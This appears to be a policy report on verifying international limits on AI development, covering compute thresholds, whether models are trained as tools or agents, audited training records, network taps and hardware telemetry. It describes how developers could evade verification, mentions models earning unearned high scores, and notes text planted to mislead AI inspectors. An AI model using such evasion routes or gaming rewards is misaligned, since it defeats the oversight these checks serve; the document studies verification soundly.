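Even an accurate count of operations may be a poor guide to danger. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the disclosure by saying that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms and that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ would miss some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, which the 10,000-chip cluster would reach in 29 days.

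The disclosure soon raised doubts about treaties that rely on limiting computing. In a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN worried that clusters too small to monitor might soon be dangerous, or might be already. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous abilities require. Anthropic's statement covered most but not all of its models, and Nesov guessed that the strongest had used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, a cap would still restrain the most capable systems, but for less time than its designers expected.

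Pretraining loss also cannot reliably distinguish tools from agents. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) considers a proposal by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI that companies agree on limits based partly on this loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training begins. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so it is closer to ability than a count of operations is. But it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a model that suggests lines of code and one that completes whole projects could share the same pretrained network and have the same loss.

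A developer can also split a training run across many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. Two such sites would match the 10,000-chip cluster. Verifiers might therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres. Scher and Thiergart consider it more reliable to track the chips from the factory onwards.

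Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, argues that even correct totals, such as the number of training operations or the split between training and inference, reveal little about whether a developer is following rules on which models it may run and for what. The coding company's total of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be the same whether the model had practised single lines or entire projects. Cankaya wants the verifier to hold evidence that identifies every piece of work, down to each pass of data through the network. The developer would keep the records and give the verifier only cryptographic commitments, short codes that no longer match if the records are changed. The verifier could later demand a random sample of the records to check. Cankaya presents this as a draft and asks readers whether it attempts too much.

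### Listing what is permitted

Records that detailed would allow another way to check for an absence. A rule can list the work that developers may do and ban everything else. The inspector then has to establish that the declared work accounts for all the chips and that each item matches an entry on the list. If both are true, the developer has not used those chips for forbidden work. Baker and colleagues base their whole framework on this logic. The MIRI draft applies it to medium-sized training runs, which may use only approved techniques.

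For the coding assistant, an entry might specify a set of weights, the code and data that produced them, and a scaffold that returns one suggestion and stops. Using the same weights in a scaffold with a loop would be a violation, and the inspector would not have to prove that the result was an agent.

| What the inspector finds | If the rule lists forbidden work | If the rule lists permitted work |
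|---|---|---|
| A training method that nobody has classified | Legal unless it fits a forbidden category | Violation until approved |
| An approved model in an unapproved scaffold | Violation only if the inspector can show that it is an agent | Violation |
| A harmless experiment that the developer did not register | Legal | Violation |
| Approved model and scaffold, but a customer's own software runs them in a loop | Violation only if the inspector discovers the use | Looks legal unless the list also restricts use |

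AI companies change their code constantly, and waiting for approval each time, even for harmless experiments, would slow the research that a tool-only rule is supposed to protect. Broader entries in the list of approved work would reduce the delay, but an entry such as "research on coding models" would permit almost anything.

The customer's loop is harder to verify. The software that turns a model's suggestions into a finished project can run on an ordinary laptop, so the data centre receives only a series of requests, each of which looks permissible. Cankaya considers the use of approved models for forbidden purposes the hardest violation to detect, and would add a list of forbidden uses to the list of approved models and scaffolds. Baker and colleagues also expect that small deployments could go undetected within the margin of error of power meters and similar sensors.

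Somebody must also decide what belongs on the list of permitted work, which requires knowing whether a system is a tool. A regulator would make this decision in advance, with the developer's cooperation, and could refuse doubtful cases. But if the regulator mistakenly approved an agent as a tool, inspectors could confirm that every chip was doing permitted work while the agent ran. Baker and colleagues warn that a rule can be easy to check and still miss the aim of the policy, whether it limits training operations or sets a maximum score on a test. They recommend cautious thresholds where precise ones are impossible, with regular reassessment.

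## Are tools and agents still trained differently?

A regulator deciding whether to approve a model as a tool could start by looking at how the developer trained it. That would work for some narrow scientific programs, but much less well for general assistants, because developers now train the same model to answer questions and to carry out long tasks.

*Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, already described such training in July 2025. The company generated agent data on a large scale and then applied RL in real and simulated environments. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer model, which DeepSeek presents as a fast, affordable assistant for daily work. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 45 trillion tokens, fine-tuned it on examples, and then applied RL to tasks that each consist of a problem, an environment and a system for checking the result.

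For office work, DeepSeek built imitations of the business software that its staff and partners use. For coding, it had AI agents turn public software projects into exercises. One agent picked a starting point and wrote the requirements. Another prepared a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the model can run programs. Several more attempted the task, and another looked for errors and loopholes. Training required millions of sandboxes at once.

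The training algorithm was standard. DeepSeek attributes essentially all the gains from post-training to better tasks and environments, so an inspector who read only the training code would miss most of what made the model a good agent.

### Two recipes, stage by stage

Two reports from late 2026 give enough detail for a comparison. *K2-Horizon* (2026) comes from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, which published its finished models along with their data, code and intermediate versions. The largest is a general-purpose model with 375 billion weights. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), from Microsoft, describes a model with 4 billion weights that operates a desktop computer by mouse, keyboard and typed commands.

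| Stage | K2-Horizon | Mage-VL-Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, with synthetic text that includes plans and tool calls | Microsoft started from an existing general model of images and text |
| Mid-training (more prediction, on selected data) | 1.9 trillion tokens of long documents, reasoning, code and transcripts of agents at work | Finding items on a screen, reasoning before acting, and writing tool commands (15% of the computing) |
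| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | After RL: 330 billion tokens, including sessions at a command line | Before RL, in three rounds: mouse and keyboard, then code and commands, then both together (51%) |
| RL | Five specialist copies, which the developers then merged into one model | 1,988 desktop tasks (34%) |

The developers trained the five specialist copies of K2-Horizon in searching, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. They then merged the copies by combining their weights, which took a few minutes and kept most of what each copy had gained. A developer can therefore transfer agent skills from one copy of a model to another almost at once.

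Microsoft's last stage needed two kinds of machine. Ordinary processors in 70 servers could run 1,120 simulated desktops, while 32 graphics chips ran the model and trained it. Some episodes lasted more than 40 minutes, so the system trained on finished episodes while others were still going. (Whether an inspector could detect this pattern from outside is a question about hardware measurements.)

Both models became better agents at every training stage for which their developers published a score. Mage-VL-Cowork scored 45.6 per cent on a set of 361 desktop tasks after its first round of demonstrations, 55.8 per cent after the third and 66.0 per cent after RL, compared with 72.4 per cent for people. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks done at a live command line, K2-Horizon passed 37.8 per cent of its attempts after mid-training, 46.1 per cent after RL and 70.2 per cent at release.

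Detailed records can show where a habit came from. At the end of mid-training, K2-Horizon often repeated the same commands when a program stalled, and fewer than 5 per cent of these repeated commands were instructions to wait. By release, nearly all of its repeated commands were instructions to wait. In the demonstrations for the last stage of training, the agent waited in 70 per cent of the turns that followed unchanged output, whereas it never did so in the command-line transcripts from the end of mid-training.

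Neither recipe would stand out in a count of operations. Everything in K2-Horizon's training except its RL took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per token for each of the 24 billion weights the model uses for any one token. That exceeds the MIRI draft's cap but is a quarter of the level at which Aguirre would require developers to start reporting. Microsoft puts its five stages at 7.8 × 10²¹ operations, excluding the original pre-training, which is less than a tenth of what the MIRI draft allows for further training of an existing model. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could perform that many operations in about half an hour, though the slow desktops would make the real training take much longer.

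### When does a recipe become agent training?

The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, places the boundary between tool and agent training within RL. In ordinary RL, the grader scores a single response. In what Kuaishou calls agentic RL, the model takes many steps in an environment, such as one of more than 150 simulated sets of software tools, and the score depends largely on the environment's final state.

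This boundary comes too late for K2-Horizon, which could complete more than a third of its command-line tasks before RL began. Until then, its developers had trained it only to predict the next token, but some of the training text consisted of transcripts in which an agent issues a command, reads the result and issues another. They deliberately added these transcripts at the start of mid-training, whereas other developers often leave them for post-training.

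The institute included some agent material even earlier, in pre-training. The pre-training data contain about 80 billion tokens of conversations, some with tool calls and their results, and nearly 900 billion tokens of synthetic planning documents with timelines, budgets and lists of risks. The planning documents are weak evidence that a developer is building an agent, since a harmless chatbot should also be able to draft a project plan. The tool calls are stronger evidence, but a chatbot also makes tool calls when it looks up the weather.

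The most defensible boundary is probably the first large-scale use of transcripts in which a system acts, observes the result and acts again. Microsoft crossed it in the second of its five stages, and the Abu Dhabi institute crossed it by the start of mid-training. An inspector would have to search trillions of tokens to apply this boundary, and the law would have to set a maximum number of transcripts, because ordinary web pages may contain some.

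### Four possible markers

A regulator could look for features of the training tasks instead of a training stage. Four candidate features are many steps in each episode, actions that change an environment, a reward for finishing the task, and tasks that are general rather than narrow. The table shows how they apply to several kinds of training. The mathematics tool in the table is hypothetical. It builds a proof line by line and submits each line to a proof checker.

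| What the developer trains | Many steps | Changes an environment | Reward for finishing | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that predicts protein structures | No | No | No | No |
| K2-Horizon's reasoning copy | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| K2-Horizon's search copy | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Mathematics tool that builds proofs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coding assistant that repairs software | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
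| Mage-VL-Cowork's last stage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A reward for finishing the task is the least useful marker. It appears in almost every row, because solving an equation also counts as finishing a task. For example, the reasoning copy of K2-Horizon gave one answer to each problem in mathematics, science, logic or programming, and a grader scored whether the answer was right.

A marker that required the model to change its environment would exempt the search copy, which only looked up documents, read them and submitted an answer. It would also exempt an agent that spends days researching how to break into a bank's computers, as long as somebody else carried out the break-in.

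Counting steps flags the search copy, but also the proof tool and the coding assistant. The count can also fall as an agent improves, so a competent agent would meet a limit on steps more easily than a clumsy one. K2-Horizon's office-work copy went from 20 turns per task to 14 during RL, while its score rose and its transcripts grew by a third. Mage-VL-Cowork needed 25 calls to the model per task after its first round of demonstrations and 19 after RL.

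That leaves generality, the only property that separates the desktop agent from the proof tool and the coding assistant. An inspector can learn from the record only how broad the training tasks were, but the model's ability may be broader. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, found that large-scale RL for coding agents also improved the model's results on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Xiaomi had prepared more than 100,000 coding tasks. K2-Horizon's score on command-line tasks also rose by eight points during RL that included no such tasks. A developer could therefore truthfully declare only coding tasks and still obtain a model with skills well beyond coding.

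The reports suggest that deliberate variety in training is a fifth marker, and it may be more telling. While training K2-Horizon's search and office-work copies, the developers kept changing the names of the tools and the wording of the instructions so that the model would not depend on one scaffold. Kuaishou also randomised tool names, and DeepSeek trained its model in several scaffolds, including versions of Anthropic's Claude Code. A coding assistant that will only run in the scaffold listed on its approval has less need for this variety, but its maker could rightly reply that software changes and a robust tool is better than a brittle one. An inspector could therefore treat deliberate variety as a reason to ask more questions, but hardly as proof of a violation.

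### How little training is enough?

All these markers work only if agent training is large enough to notice in the record. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how small that training can be. They collected 60 requests from working developers and researchers and wrote 18 more with GPT-5's help, based on changes to public software projects. Four doctoral students then worked through all 78 with GPT-5 in a command-line scaffold, retrying until each was complete. The transcripts averaged 42,400 tokens.

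Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion weights, on these 78 transcripts. The model's average score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long software and research tasks, rose from 45.1 to 73.5 per cent. They also trained other copies of the model on three larger collections of agent data. The copy trained on 10,000 coding examples scored only 47.8 per cent, and the other two scored below the original model.

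The 78 transcripts contain about 3.3 million tokens. Even counting all 355 billion weights, one pass through the transcripts takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, which the 10,000-chip cluster would complete in less than two seconds.

However, the result is narrower than it sounds. GLM-4.5's developers had built it for reasoning, coding and agent work, and it could already call tools reliably, so the demonstrations probably taught it to apply skills it already had. The test also had only ten tasks, and one of them is very similar to the sample request that Xiao and colleagues print, for a board game that grows from a simple page into an expert opponent. The average of seven other scores for coding and tool use rose only from about 42 to 46 per cent with the scaffold's tools, and from 48.7 to 50 per cent without them.

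Microsoft started from a less capable model and needed far more data. Its 4-billion-weight model tended to give short, direct answers without reasoning first or writing valid tool commands. To turn it into a desktop agent, Microsoft generated 293,806 tasks and used 318,837 demonstrations in the third round of fine-tuning alone. Even so, at Microsoft's figure of about 16 cents each, generating the tasks would have cost only about $46,000, not counting the work of setting up the process and recording the demonstrations. A company that already sells a large general assistant is closer to the position of Xiao and colleagues than to Microsoft's.

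Demonstrations are not always necessary either. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), a study of robot control, set out to train a small Qwen model by RL alone on nine tasks with five variations each. In every round, the model made eight attempts at each of 16 variations, for a total of 128 episodes. An inspector would have to count these episodes to know how much agent training had taken place, since the list of tasks would be short and there would be no demonstrations to count.

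A stricter rule could forbid training on agent tasks altogether and allow RL only on reasoning problems with a single answer. It is uncertain whether that would keep a model from becoming a better agent. K2-Horizon improved at the command line, but three of the five specialist copies had practised in environments, so the improvement can't be attributed to reasoning training alone. Xiaomi's result is about the effect of agent training on reasoning, which is the opposite direction.

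The smallest model in the *K2-Horizon* family offers a hint that a model can be good at reasoning without being equally good at using tools. Its RL covered mathematics, coding, science and following instructions. It solved 48.5 per cent of the problems in a 2026 mathematics competition, against 38.8 per cent for a Qwen model twice its size, but scored only 28 per cent on a test of tool use, where the Qwen model scored 43.6. This is weak evidence because the models differ in size and earlier training. A proper experiment would train one model on reasoning problems alone and test it as an agent before and after. Outsiders could run that experiment, since the institute has published versions of its models from every stage of training.

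### Designs that are meant not to act

Some systems are still trained differently from agents, and their purpose lets them avoid these ambiguities. A program that predicts protein structures, for example, learns from proteins whose structures are already known. Its training record contains sequences, structures and a measure of error, and its output is a set of coordinates. An inspector could confirm each of these, and a scaffold could not turn the coordinates into general commands.

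Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues want to extend that safety to a far more general system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would represent their uncertainty. The proposal is the most developed version of the "oracle" that Aguirre mentions as a possible way out.

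A law that required this design would make the inspector's task easier in one respect. The permitted recipe could consist of data, a score for the accuracy of predictions, and nothing else. The inspector would then check that the record contained those items and no environments, rollouts or rewards for completed tasks. (That assumes the record is true, which needs checks of its own.)

But K2-Horizon learned to act at a command line from prediction alone, before any RL. A law that specified only the training method would permit this, so the law would also have to keep transcripts of agents out of the training data. Developers would resist that because the transcripts also teach a model about software and research.

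A training record also can't rule out misuse of a genuine predictor. A user could write a scaffold that repeatedly queries the predictor for the command most likely to complete an online purchase, then runs each command it returns. The resulting agent might be slow or clumsy because nobody trained the predictor for this purpose, but a short round of fine-tuning might fix that.

The main advantage of requiring a particular design is that it would change what counts as suspicious. Sandboxes, tool calls and agent transcripts are now normal parts of an assistant's training, so an inspector learns very little from finding them. If the law allowed only predictors, a single set of rollouts would be a violation.

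## What could training records prove?

A regulator who approves a model because of how the developer trained it has to trust the training record. A dishonest developer could leave out the rollouts or describe a run that never took place. The verifier therefore needs to know whether the declared recipe produced the model and whether that recipe trains an agent. Existing methods mostly address the first question.

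### An inspection, step by step

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, designed an inspection for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model and want to know whether it did the work. A regulator could use much the same procedure on the maker of the coding assistant:

1. Before training, the developer declares the starting weights, code, data and settings. For reinforcement learning, it would add the environments and the reward rules. It puts each file through a hash function, a formula that turns any file into a short code, and gives the verifier only the codes. These are the cryptographic commitments.
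2. During training, the developer commits to a record of every step and regularly saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the state of the run. The weights alone are not enough. To continue the run in exactly the same way, the verifier also needs the training algorithm's running averages, the state of the random-number generator and the current position in the data.
3. After the last step, the developer seals the record by sending the verifier a single code that depends on all the others.
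4. Only then does the verifier choose which steps to check, using random numbers that nobody could have predicted.
5. The developer hands over the checkpoint before each chosen step and the data that followed it. The verifier repeats the training from there and compares the result with the record.

Commitments prevent the developer from changing a record, but a developer can also commit to an invented number. Re-execution is what exposes the invention.

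Xia and colleagues tried the procedure on a 100-step fine-tuning run of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, after planting false records at three steps. The verifier picked ten steps at random. The first seven it checked were correct, but the eighth was one of the false ones. Its recorded weight change had a size of zero, but re-running the step gave about 0.085. The verifier stopped there, after 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the original training. Checking eight steps took that long because the verifier had to work forward from a checkpoint each time, which meant re-running 34 steps in all.

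### From stolen models to arms control

The method began as a way to settle disputes over ownership. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed it so that the owner of a stolen model could prove who had trained it. The owner would keep checkpoints and a list of the data used at each step, and an independent expert would re-run the training between a few of the checkpoints. A thief with only the final weights would have to work backwards to invent a training history, which Jia and colleagues argued takes at least as much computing as honest training.

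Researchers soon found ways around the scheme. Several of the original team helped write a critique, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). According to a summary by Xia and colleagues, one weakness is that a verifier who accepts small differences between the record and the re-run leaves a cheat some room to alter the model.

A regulator may also face a more determined opponent than a thief, who wants to avoid the cost of training. A state with a secret programme might spend more on a false record than it spent on the original run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore sets a stricter standard, proof-of-training-data, under which the developer must not be able to find a second set of data that would fit the same weights.

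Choi and colleagues require the developer to derive the initial weights and the order of the data from a hash of the data. Any change to the declared data would then produce a completely different order, which would not fit the checkpoints. They also found that a model predicts text from the latest stretch of training unusually well, and that this advantage then fades. A verifier can therefore test whether each checkpoint shows the advantage on the data that supposedly came just before it. When run on 1 per cent of the data, the new tests use about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the training run.

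In experiments, mostly on the small language model GPT-2, these methods countered all known attacks on proof-of-learning. But Choi and colleagues warn that a developer could still add a modest amount of undeclared data in a few places without being caught. This is a serious gap for a tool-only rule because a small amount of data can improve an agent. The 78 demonstrations that Xiao and colleagues used to do this amount to about one token for every four million in the 13-trillion-token run from the earlier example.

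### How many records should the verifier draw?

Exact re-execution would reveal even a small addition, but only if the verifier happened to draw the right record. If the verifier draws a share *q* of the records, and *k* of them contain a violation, the chance of drawing at least one of those is approximately

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

With 1 per cent of the records drawn and 300 containing a violation, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

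| Records that contain a violation | Chance of drawing one if the verifier draws 1% | If the verifier draws 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 41% |
| 78 | 54% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | Practically 100% |

The top two rows could describe the same violation. 78 forbidden transcripts make 78 records if the developer commits to each transcript separately, but only five if it commits to whole training steps of 16 transcripts each. Verifiers should therefore insist on detailed records, as Cankaya does.

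When violations make up a fixed share of the records, the chance of finding one depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the total number of records. By the same arithmetic as for the 300 failed projects, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of exposing a developer that falsified 1 per cent of its records, whether the data centre produced a million records or a billion. Unreliable checks can also work if there are enough of them. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for auditing companies that run models for customers, gives the example of a company that cheats on a tenth of its answers and an auditor whose test detects only 1 per cent of the false ones. About 3,000 checks would still have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the company.

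Re-running 1 per cent of the 90-day training run would occupy about 100 chips for 90 days, if the verifier samples whole stretches between checkpoints and the chips work as efficiently as in the original run. Xia and colleagues tried to reduce the computation such audits need by sampling steps with unusual readings more often. This cut audit time by 49 to 67 per cent for one kind of planted violation, but raised it by 38 per cent for another kind that left the readings looking normal. They also set the number of checks using information about the violations that a real verifier would not have.

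The arithmetic assumes that the draw is random, that each check works, and above all that the records are complete. If the developer secretly trained a second copy of the model, the verifier could re-run all the recorded training of the first copy and find nothing wrong. The records must also cover the training of any earlier model that the developer started from. Microsoft built its desktop agent on an existing general model, so a perfect record of the five stages that Microsoft added would not establish what the model had already learned.

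### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Inspectors could test whether training records are complete by collecting evidence that the developer does not control. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that software built into AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chips' memory. An inspector could later retrieve the snapshots and ask the developer to show which declared training run each one came from. But the snapshots are only as reliable as the chips, and rival states would struggle to agree on a chip they both trust.

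Two designs from 2026 avoid that problem by monitoring the cables instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a network tap, a device that copies traffic, on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer stores the data. A simple glass splitter in the outgoing fibre gives the developer a copy of everything the verifier receives, so both sides can confirm that no secrets are leaving.

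When a programmer uses the coding assistant, for example, the tap records a hash covering the request, the suggestion and all other traffic at that moment. Months later, the verifier can pick a hash and demand the data that produced it. Under the wider system Cankaya proposes, a developer that cannot produce matching data fails the inspection. If the data match, the verifier has the computation repeated to check whether the declared model would have given that output.

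This repetition takes place in a secure evaluation facility inside the developer's data centre, connected to outside networks only by a few tightly controlled links. The facility contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters all repeat the same work, and the facility releases a verdict only if their results agree. Each side can use fast commercial chips that it doesn't fully trust, because a much simpler computer gives the chips the inputs but withholds the developer's claimed result, so they have to do the calculation and can't copy the answer. If everything is in order, the verifier learns little more than that the chosen hashes passed.

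In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps at the outer boundary would cost less than 0.01 per cent as much as the data centre. They are meant to make it very hard to get the results of training out unnoticed, which works only if guards and inspectors ensure that there is no other way out. They would not directly reveal training that stays inside the cluster. To check training itself, the verifier would need either a boundary around the whole training cluster or taps on the connections between its chips. Those connections carry far more data, so the taps would probably have to record random samples.

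Engineers have begun to build parts of such a system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after the employees' statement of July 2026, describes two pilots. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is combining network taps with re-execution on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Its comparison method, DiFR, can check a model's output even when the re-run doesn't match it exactly. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded team can attack it. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

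Amodo lists three claims that such systems might verify: that a cluster is running models rather than training them, that it is running a particular model that has passed agreed tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. A verifier could use all three under a tool-only rule, but only after someone decides which models and training recipes count as tools.

### Training that does not repeat exactly

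Re-execution works best when an honest re-run gives exactly the same numbers, but re-running ordinary training does not. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums into thousands of parts and may combine them in a different order each time.

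The simplest response is to tolerate small differences. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking training, measures how far the re-run's final weights are from the recorded ones, relative to how far the weights moved during that stretch of training. This places little burden on the developer, but it has the same weakness that critics found in proof-of-learning.

Alternatively, the developer can fix the order of every sum. When Xia and colleagues did this for models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 steps they re-ran matched to the last digit. Training a 7-billion-weight model took 13 to 50 per cent longer, depending on the length of the texts. The verifier needed the same type of chip and the same software.

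*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for matching hardware. The team, at the company Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any step of its pre-training on an Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get identical numbers. Volunteers could each check a few steps and together cover the whole run. Training this way cost about five times as much as an optimised run, which few companies would accept for a model the size of the coding assistant.

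It may be possible to avoid most of the loss of performance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that the rounding errors of common inference software are often predictable. If the developer records details such as how many requests the chip handled together, a verifier can reproduce the output exactly, even on different hardware, using a program that imitates the developer's chips. The errors are then useful evidence of which chips and software the developer used. However, the paper covers inference rather than training, and the program is still slow.

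### Environments that change

Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model generates its training data during training. Choi and colleagues say their method does not apply to it, since a developer cannot commit in advance to the order of data that do not exist yet.

A verifier could still check a rollout piece by piece. The model's commands come from inference, which is repeatable if the developer kept the weights, the inputs and the random numbers. The score is repeatable if the developer committed to the grader. So is the change to the weights, provided the record includes the order in which finished rollouts reached the training algorithm. (In Microsoft's desktop training, that order depended on chance.)

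If the environment is a sandbox with no outside connections, its responses can usually be checked by restarting it from a saved state and replaying the run. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) applied this to two environments. It linked hashes of every environment step and every weight update in a chain, then replayed the environments from their recorded starting conditions. But according to the paper, a successful replay does not prove that the logging software recorded the run faithfully.

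A verifier cannot restart a live website, because the page may have changed or disappeared. A network tap would help, since it would have recorded a commitment to the page as it entered the cluster. The verifier could then confirm what the model received without requesting the page again. A rule could also limit declared training to environments that developers can save and replay. This would make inspection easier, but models would get less practice with the changing websites that their users visit.

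### Protecting trade secrets

The inspections designed by Choi and colleagues and by Xia and colleagues require the developer to show the verifier its weights and data. Few companies would agree to that, especially if the verifier works for a rival state. The secure evaluation facility could address this problem, but it creates a new target for spies. Cankaya considers even a leak of a few bits potentially serious because the verifier's own computers handle the secrets there.

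Another answer is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement about secret data without revealing it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses one to audit a finished model. The developer first commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses test texts and a scoring method, and the developer proves the model's score. For a model with 13 billion weights, generating the proof took 131 seconds and checking it took less than half a second. The method is fast because it skips the training history. It could expose a false claim about a model's test performance, but it can't show whether the developer trained the model on rollouts.

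An AI system could also read the secrets and report only a conclusion. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a model examines private documents inside protected hardware, and a second model checks its answer for leaks. Cankaya would not rely on such hardware between rival states, because each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

### Does the recipe train an agent?

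If the coding assistant's record passes every check, the verifier knows what the developer did but still has to judge it. Re-execution cannot help, because it reproduces a harmful training recipe as faithfully as a harmless one. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data that the developer has declared. Donaghy and colleagues note that their audit lets people identify biases a model may have but does not remove them.

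Someone therefore has to read the record. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a model trained by reinforcement learning, illustrates the work involved. The model's developers audited their own training for technical faults and for high scores that the model had not properly earned. Every one to three days, they extracted the tool results, rewards and errors from 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in 147 environments, and software searched these for suspicious patterns. For the three best sessions in each environment, the developers reconstructed what the model had made and checked what it did.

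An inspector looking for agent training could begin with the same files. High-scoring rollouts are especially informative, because they contain the behaviour that the training made more likely. But most signs of agent training also have an innocent explanation:

| What the inspector reads | Possible sign of agent training | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools and permitted commands | The model can run programs and change files | The developer wants to test whether suggested code works |
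| Reward rules | The score depends on the finished project | A good suggestion must not break the rest of the program |
| High-scoring rollouts | The model recovers from errors and continues for hundreds of steps | Some software faults take many steps to repair |
| Training text | It includes many transcripts of agents | The transcripts also teach the model about software |
| Earlier and merged versions of the model | One copy practised office work and web searches | The developer wanted it to understand documents better |

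A random sample of rollouts can show what kind of training dominates. If half of all rollouts are whole projects, a sample of 300 will almost certainly give an estimate between 44 and 56 per cent. Random sampling is much less useful for finding a few unusual rollouts among millions, and a few may be enough to train a model to act as an autonomous agent.

Even a record with none of these signs would not prove that the developer built only a tool. An inspector can learn from an authentic record what the developer trained the model to do, but the model may be able to do more, as happened with K2-Horizon and Xiaomi's model.

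Reading the records also takes a long time. An inspector who draws 1 per cent of 100,000 sessions has 1,000 to read. If they are as long as the transcripts that Xiao and colleagues collected, each takes about two hours, so one person would need a full working year. The developers of Avalon-M1 ran a new audit every few days. Cankaya therefore expects AI models to do most of the reading inside the secure facility. These models would have to resist text that a developer had planted in the records to mislead them, and avoid raising so many false alarms that people stopped investigating. But as long as the developer has to keep the data behind its commitments, the verifier can recheck old records with better software, so a developer hiding agent training would also have to fool future inspection methods.

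## Can hardware measurements reveal agent training?

A developer can leave agent training out of its records, but the training still has to run on chips, which draw power, heat up and move data. Telemetry, meaning readings from a chip or its surroundings, could therefore help a verifier find unrecorded work. Four studies published between June and November 2026 tested how well this works, and their detectors could usually distinguish training from inference. None tested whether telemetry can distinguish training an agent from training a tool, which is harder, partly because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference.

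### What training does to a chip

Inference requires only a forward pass, in which the chip computes the network's layers from first to last to produce a prediction. Training adds a backward pass, in which the chip works back through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. As a rule of thumb, the forward pass takes two operations per weight for each token and the backward pass takes four, for a total of six. Training on a text therefore takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it.

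High energy use alone does not prove that a chip is training a model, because serving more customers also uses more energy. Other simple measures also give overlapping readings for training and other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) found that the ratio of calculation to memory traffic fell within the training range in 35 per cent of 286 configurations that involved no training. Detectors therefore have to examine how the readings change over time.

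After the backward pass, the training algorithm changes the weights. This optimiser update moves a lot of data in and out of the chip's memory but needs little calculation, so power drops briefly. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found the update to be the clearest sign of training in a single chip's power draw.

Training on a large cluster also makes power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm. The chips work on different pieces of data, then all exchange results before the next step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a cycle of about one second, in which power is high for 55 to 80 per cent of the time and drops by about 30 per cent during the exchange. Chips that serve customers have no such steady rhythm, because the software adds and removes requests at every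 step.

### From one chip to a whole building

Nvidia's GPUs, the chips that run most AI, already report nine useful readings, including power draw, temperature and memory use, without slowing down the work. Rahman and Tajdari recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. To detect training, they used a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on each stretch of readings. On runs excluded from its training data, it correctly classified 98.2 per cent of 30-second stretches as training or not.

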